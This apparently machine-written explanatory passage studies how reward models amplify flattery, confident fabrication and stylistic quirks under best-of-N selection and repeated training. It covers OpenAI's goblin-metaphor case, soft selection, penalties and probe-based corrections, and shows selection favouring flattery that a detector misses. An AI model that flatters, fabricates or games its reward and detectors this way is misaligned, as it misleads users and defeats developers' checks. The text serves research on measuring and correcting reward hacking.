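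Even a weak correlation between reward and style can matter under strong selection. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1 within each prompt, best-of-100 sampling shifts the style by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.4, the shift is a full standard deviation. The within-prompt correlation could be smaller, though, when all the candidates come from the same language model.

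These results suggest, but don't prove, that reward models favour some models' styles. The researchers didn't hold content constant, so a reward model could favour text typical of m because m writes better answers. The correlations also don't show whether style outweighs errors.

### How a playful style filled ChatGPT with goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded style that spread through several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4 and looked for the cause.

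The metaphors were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This figure doesn't show how large the difference in reward was. The reward also may not have favoured the words themselves. If playful responses were more likely to mention goblins, rewarding playfulness would make goblins more common too, as the covariance condition predicts.

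The habit spread beyond the personality that earned the reward. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. Training can cause this because all prompts share the same weights, whereas an exact tilt would not. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

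The goblin metaphors show that a small stylistic feature can grow and spread before developers identify the reward behind it. The metaphors are harmless, so this case isn't evidence that a reward favoured harm.

### What happens when selected outputs become training data?

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness makes the creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the model produce the words even more often. Further selection then starts from a distribution in which the words are already more common.

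Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a simple version of this loop. In each round, a model produces K outputs, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. If K is very large and the new model fits its data perfectly, then

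p_next(y) ∝ p_current(y) · exp(r(y))

This is a tilt at β = 1. The second round multiplies by exp(r) again, so after t rounds

p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y))

Ten mild rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as a single tilt at β = 10. If a feature appears in 1% of outputs and adds half a point of reward, it would appear in 1.6% after one round, 11% after five and 60% after ten. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would see a modest change at first and could easily miss the trend.

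A smaller K slows the process, because no output's probability can rise more than K-fold in one round, but the end result is the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if rewards have an upper limit, repeated selection moves the model towards the highest-scoring outputs that the original could produce, and the variation in reward disappears. In experiments on small images, this process amplified the biases of the reward used for selection.

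Mixing in data from the original distribution limits the drift. In the same example, if half of each round's training data came from the original distribution, the feature would level off at about 2.6%. If the feature added a full point of reward instead of half a point, it would level off at about 23%, so mixing in original data protects much less when the reward gap is large.

In real training, developers mix many sources of data and change the reward between models, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the growth came from reused outputs. Another risk is that people's preferences themselves drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change along with the model's outputs.

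The formula also suggests why removing a faulty reward may not be enough. If r = 0 for every output, each new model reproduces the previous model's distribution, so the feature stops growing but doesn't decline. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and also filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, needed an explicit instruction to suppress the creature words.

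## Can softer sampling or a corrected reward prevent it?

Softer sampling helps when a reward model's errors are mainly among its highest scores. It should help much less with flattery or fabrication that already earns above-average scores. Correcting the reward can return one behaviour to its base rate, but this requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour and can make other harmful behaviours more common.

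### Selecting less strictly

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β · r), instead of always returning the top scorer. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With enough candidates, its output follows the tilted distribution for the chosen β.

Khalaf and colleagues look for the selection strength at which the average true reward peaks. They replace each proxy reward with its rank among the base model's responses. As soft selection gets stricter, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, across the selected responses, between the true reward and this rank. Stricter selection helps while the covariance is positive, so their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the strength at which the covariance reaches zero. HedgeTune can also tune N in ordinary best-of-N.

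HedgeTune needs true-reward scores only once, for a sample of responses. These might come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every response. If that judge rewards flattery as much as the reward model does, the tuning will not detect a problem.

The method also relies on the average true reward having at most one peak as selection gets stricter. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails in some cases. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 1%. A single draw is good 41% of the time. Best-of-N raises this to 63% at N = 3, but it falls to 29% at N = 25 and rises to 87% at N = 200. The claim does hold if quality rises and then falls only once as proxy reward increases. Many reward models may fit this description, but checking the whole curve of average true reward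 is safer than solving for one point.

In a synthetic test, the researchers sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top scorers. When they reversed it for the top 5%, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using an established reward model to stand in for the true reward. In cases where the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell, tuned soft selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was β = 0, which means no selection.

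Results from robotics are more modest. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose 75 possible movements at each step and used a deliberately inaccurate simulator to choose one. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of episodes. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, always choosing the top-scoring movement raised this to 48.7%, and soft selection raised it to 53.0%. When the predicted positions of objects had random errors, the rates were only 44.5% and 45.8%. No single β worked best for every kind of error.

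### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Another approach keeps best-of-N but lowers the scores of responses unlike those the language model usually writes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts well on familiar text and badly on unusual text, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The corrected score is

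r − λ · (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires only prompts and the language model's own responses, with no human labels.

The experiments tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The network was trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and also tested on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and general reasoning (BigBench-Hard). Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

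| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, so using the reward model's scores made results worse.

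Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required answer format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, the penalty put a short, correct and properly formatted solution first. A familiar format is a useful clue on these benchmarks, but it wouldn't help distinguish a polite falsehood from a polite correction.

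### Why ordinary flattery gets through

Both methods work best when the reward model is reliable on typical responses and misleading only on rare, high-scoring ones. But flattery and fabrication can be typical responses. None of these experiments measured either behaviour, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

In the five-class example from the section on which behaviour comes first, the share of correct answers peaks near β = 0.35, so a method that maximised that share would stop there. At that setting, flattery would already have risen from 5% to 7.3% and fabrication from 15% to 18.4%. Minimising harmful responses would instead mean setting β = 0, because their total share rises as soon as β increases from zero.

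Softer selection still limits the damage. Soft best-of-N at β = 1 with many candidates would return flattery about 13% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary best-of-16. But it does so by giving the reward less influence, including the part that favours correct answers over abuse and admissions of ignorance.

Using the same β for every prompt also works poorly when the reward model favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. In the earlier example, where agreement scores higher on 35% of prompts, the best β is about 0.5. It lowers overall agreement from 20% to 18.8% but raises it to 29% on that 35% of prompts.

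A penalty on unfamiliar responses should do little to reduce common harms such as flattery. If one response in 20 flatters the user, the network is trained on plenty of flattery and learns to predict the reward model's activations on it, so the penalty should be small. The penalty would help more in the variant of the example where one fabrication in a thousand scores 4 and fabrication reaches 88% at β = 4. If it lowered those outliers to the ordinary fabrication score of 1.5, fabrication would fall to 25%, but flattery would rise from 9% to 61.5%, and total harm would fall only from 98% to 86%.

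The penalty could even favour flattery. Yao and colleagues found that some instruction-tuned models nearly always give in when a user names a wrong alternative. For such a model, keeping its original answer is the unfamiliar response, so the penalty could discourage it.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

If the reward favours a harmful behaviour across ordinary responses, the direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change that prevents tilting from making a behaviour more common.

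Subtract λ from the reward of every response that shows the behaviour. The average weight of these responses, m₁, falls to exp(−βλ) · m₁, while the average weight of the others, m₀, stays the same. Tilting now multiplies the odds of the behaviour by

exp(−βλ) · m₁/m₀

The behaviour stays at its base rate when this factor is 1, so taking logarithms gives

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, tilting doesn't amplify the behaviour and λ is 0.

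This penalty also gives the closest distribution to the original tilt, measured by KL divergence from it, among all those that don't amplify the behaviour (Theorem 6 in the paper). Responses can be split into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. The KL divergence between two distributions is then the divergence between their shares of these groups, plus the average divergence within the groups. A constant penalty on one group changes only the shares and keeps the relative odds within each group the same, so the second part is zero. Moving the behaviour's share below the base rate would only add to the divergence.

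For flattery in the five-class example at β = 1, m₁ is exp(2), or 7.39, and m₀ is 2.59. The penalty is therefore log(7.39/2.59), or about 1.05. At β = 4, the penalty is about 0.85.

| Kind of response | β = 1, no penalty | β = 1, flattery penalised | β = 4, no penalty | β = 4, flattery penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.6% | 63.0% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| Admission of ignorance | 5.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
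| Confident fabrication | 23.8% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
| Flattering agreement | 13.1% | 5.0% | 61.5% | 5.0% |
| Abuse | 0.2% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All harmful responses | 37.1% | 31.2% | 86.4% | 66.5% |

The penalty reduces both flattery and total harm. But the probability taken from flattery goes to every other kind of response in proportion to its existing share, so fabrication becomes more common. The increase is small at β = 1, but at β = 4 fabrication becomes almost exactly as common as flattery was before the penalty.

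Penalising both behaviours avoids this. At β = 1, penalties of about 1.20 for flattery and 0.70 for fabrication return both behaviours to their base rates and raise correct answers to 73%. The flattery penalty must be larger than before because penalising fabrication lowers the average weight of the non-flattering responses.

The right penalty also depends on β. When β is close to zero, it equals the mean reward gap. If a few responses with the behaviour score very high, a penalty chosen at a low β can be too small at a high one. In the earlier example where 1% of agreeing responses score 3, no penalty is needed at β = 1. At β = 4, agreement rises to 88% without a penalty, and preventing that rise requires a penalty of about 0.85.

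### One penalty for every prompt

A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts in which the user holds a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement across these prompts at or below the base rate.

Average agreement can stay the same even when agreement rises sharply on some prompts. In the example with a 35–65 split, agreement rises from 20% to 24.8% at β = 2. A single penalty of about 0.24 brings the average back to 20%, but agreement is still 53% on the prompts that favour it and 2% on the rest. Separate penalties would bring the first group back to 20% and leave the second at 3.3%, for an average of about 9%.

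The formula penalises agreement only when the user is wrong, so applying it requires some way to tell. Penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming users' correct claims.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N then selected less sycophantic responses. This supports the general idea of penalizing agreement, but not the claim that the smallest penalty preserves more of the reward's benefits than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

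### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's activations instead of subtracting a separate score. They collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The average difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction p, known as a linear probe. They then remove that direction from the activations h before the model computes its reward:

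h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

At α = 1, the edit removes the direction completely. If the reward is a linear function of h, the edit subtracts a multiple of the probe's reading from the reward, much like the agreement penalty. It doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it requires pairs that isolate the bias.

The method worked well for length. With 64 candidates per prompt, the average absolute correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests. On school mathematics it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

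The edit also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. Afterward, every reward model scored the direct version of an answer higher on questions it had ranked correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. This is better than rewarding hedges everywhere, because which version scores higher now depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer.

Removing too much can destroy useful information. In the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, full removal raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged. The best strength therefore has to be found separately for each reward model.

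When Fein and colleagues applied the same approach to agreement with users' mistakes, they couldn't reduce it without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. This is compatible with Papadatos and Freedman's result, since a penalty can reduce sycophancy and still have these side effects. A direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't show whether the user is right, which Shapira and colleagues' formula assumes is known.

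### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Correcting one bias can also change other behaviours correlated with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each version four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

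| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, and so did the model's tendency to change its answers to agree with the user. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

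The covariance rule suggests how this could happen. Under a weak tilt, subtracting λ points per unit of length changes average confidence by about

−β · λ · Cov(length, confidence)

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, and penalising length raises confidence. Hedges add words, so the penalty discourages them. The reward model in this experiment also scores hedged answers much lower than direct ones, as the tests in the section on doubt showed.

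Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation shifting from length to confidence. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the reward model's preference for confidence from the direct effect of the length penalty. If training on the length penalty alone produced a similar rise in confidence, that would show the reward model's preference wasn't necessary. The penalty's size was also fixed in advance, not fitted to this reward model's length bias. It may therefore have removed useful detail as well as padding, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

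The researchers found a similar link between length and sycophancy. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement too, although sycophancy didn't change measurably in the training experiment.

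### Why a fixed test set can't confirm the correction

Most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can always tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. They construct four cases with the same test set, reward model, correction and true reward. The only difference is the base model. Every possible score on the test set is the same in all four cases, but after optimisation the correction has four different effects:

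- quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes
- quality improves but another unwanted feature also changes
- quality falls and another unwanted feature changes
- quality falls but no other unwanted feature changes

A smaller invented example shows why. Suppose a padded answer has a true quality of 0.5, a concise right answer 1 and a concise wrong answer 0. The reward model gives padded answers 2 points and both kinds of concise answer 1 point. A correction removes the extra point for padding, so all three score the same. Model A's answers are 50% padded, 45% concise and right, and 5% concise and wrong. Model B's are 50% padded, 5% concise and right, and 45% concise and wrong.

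| Model and reward at β = 2 | Padded | Concise, right | Concise, wrong | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original reward | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Model A, corrected reward | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Model B, original reward | 88% | 1% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Model B, corrected reward | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.30 |

The correction improves Model A's answers and makes Model B's worse. A fixed test set gives the same result for both because it doesn't measure which concise answers each model tends to write.

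The theorem shows only that such tests can't guarantee success; they may still be useful. If the test responses are a large random sample from the base model, one can estimate the effect of a tilt by reweighting them with exp(β · r). But this estimate is unreliable under a strong tilt if the sample misses rare responses with high rewards. A correction can also change the scale of the rewards, and so the effective tilt strength, without changing any ranking, so tests that use only rankings would miss the change.

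Testing the optimised outputs avoids these problems. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with the original reward, repeating it with the corrected one, and comparing the outputs to see how true quality and each of the other unwanted features have changed. They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by those same changes, but it gives developers a list of what to measure. The researchers also suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two base models from different families.

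These tests can't detect a shift to a behaviour that nobody measured, and they require a trustworthy measure of quality. None of the 30 published corrections in the researchers' survey came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

They also retested a method by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) that estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On one set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But tilting compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction went too far. All four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The probe method of Fein and colleagues did better and improved results for four of five reward models, although the two papers share their lead authors.

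### The detector has to work on selected outputs

Penalising a behaviour requires a way to detect it. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe. They warn that agreement is often implicit, for example when a response selects only the facts that support the user's view, and that optimisation can exploit the detector's mistakes.

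The five-class example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that the detector catches 80% of flattering responses in the base distribution and never raises a false alarm. The flattery it misses keeps its full reward of 2. With the penalties calculated earlier, the results are:

| Tilt strength β | Flattery with a perfect detector | Flattery with this detector | Share of flattery that it catches |
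|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.7% | 58% |
| 4 | 5% | 26.5% | 12% |

The detector hasn't changed, but the tilt has selected for flattery that the detector misses. A larger penalty wouldn't help much, because it would apply only to flattery the detector catches.

Khattar and colleagues observed a similar effect with robots. They discarded every movement that an inaccurate simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the highest-scoring one from the rest. Across the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe movements chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. More candidates meant more chances that a high-scoring movement would be wrongly predicted to be safe.

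Developers therefore need to measure a detector's miss rate on outputs selected with the penalty in place, using people or an independent method to find what it missed. This is harder for fabrication than for open flattery, because a reader can often recognise excessive praise from the text alone but usually has to look up a citation to discover that it was invented.
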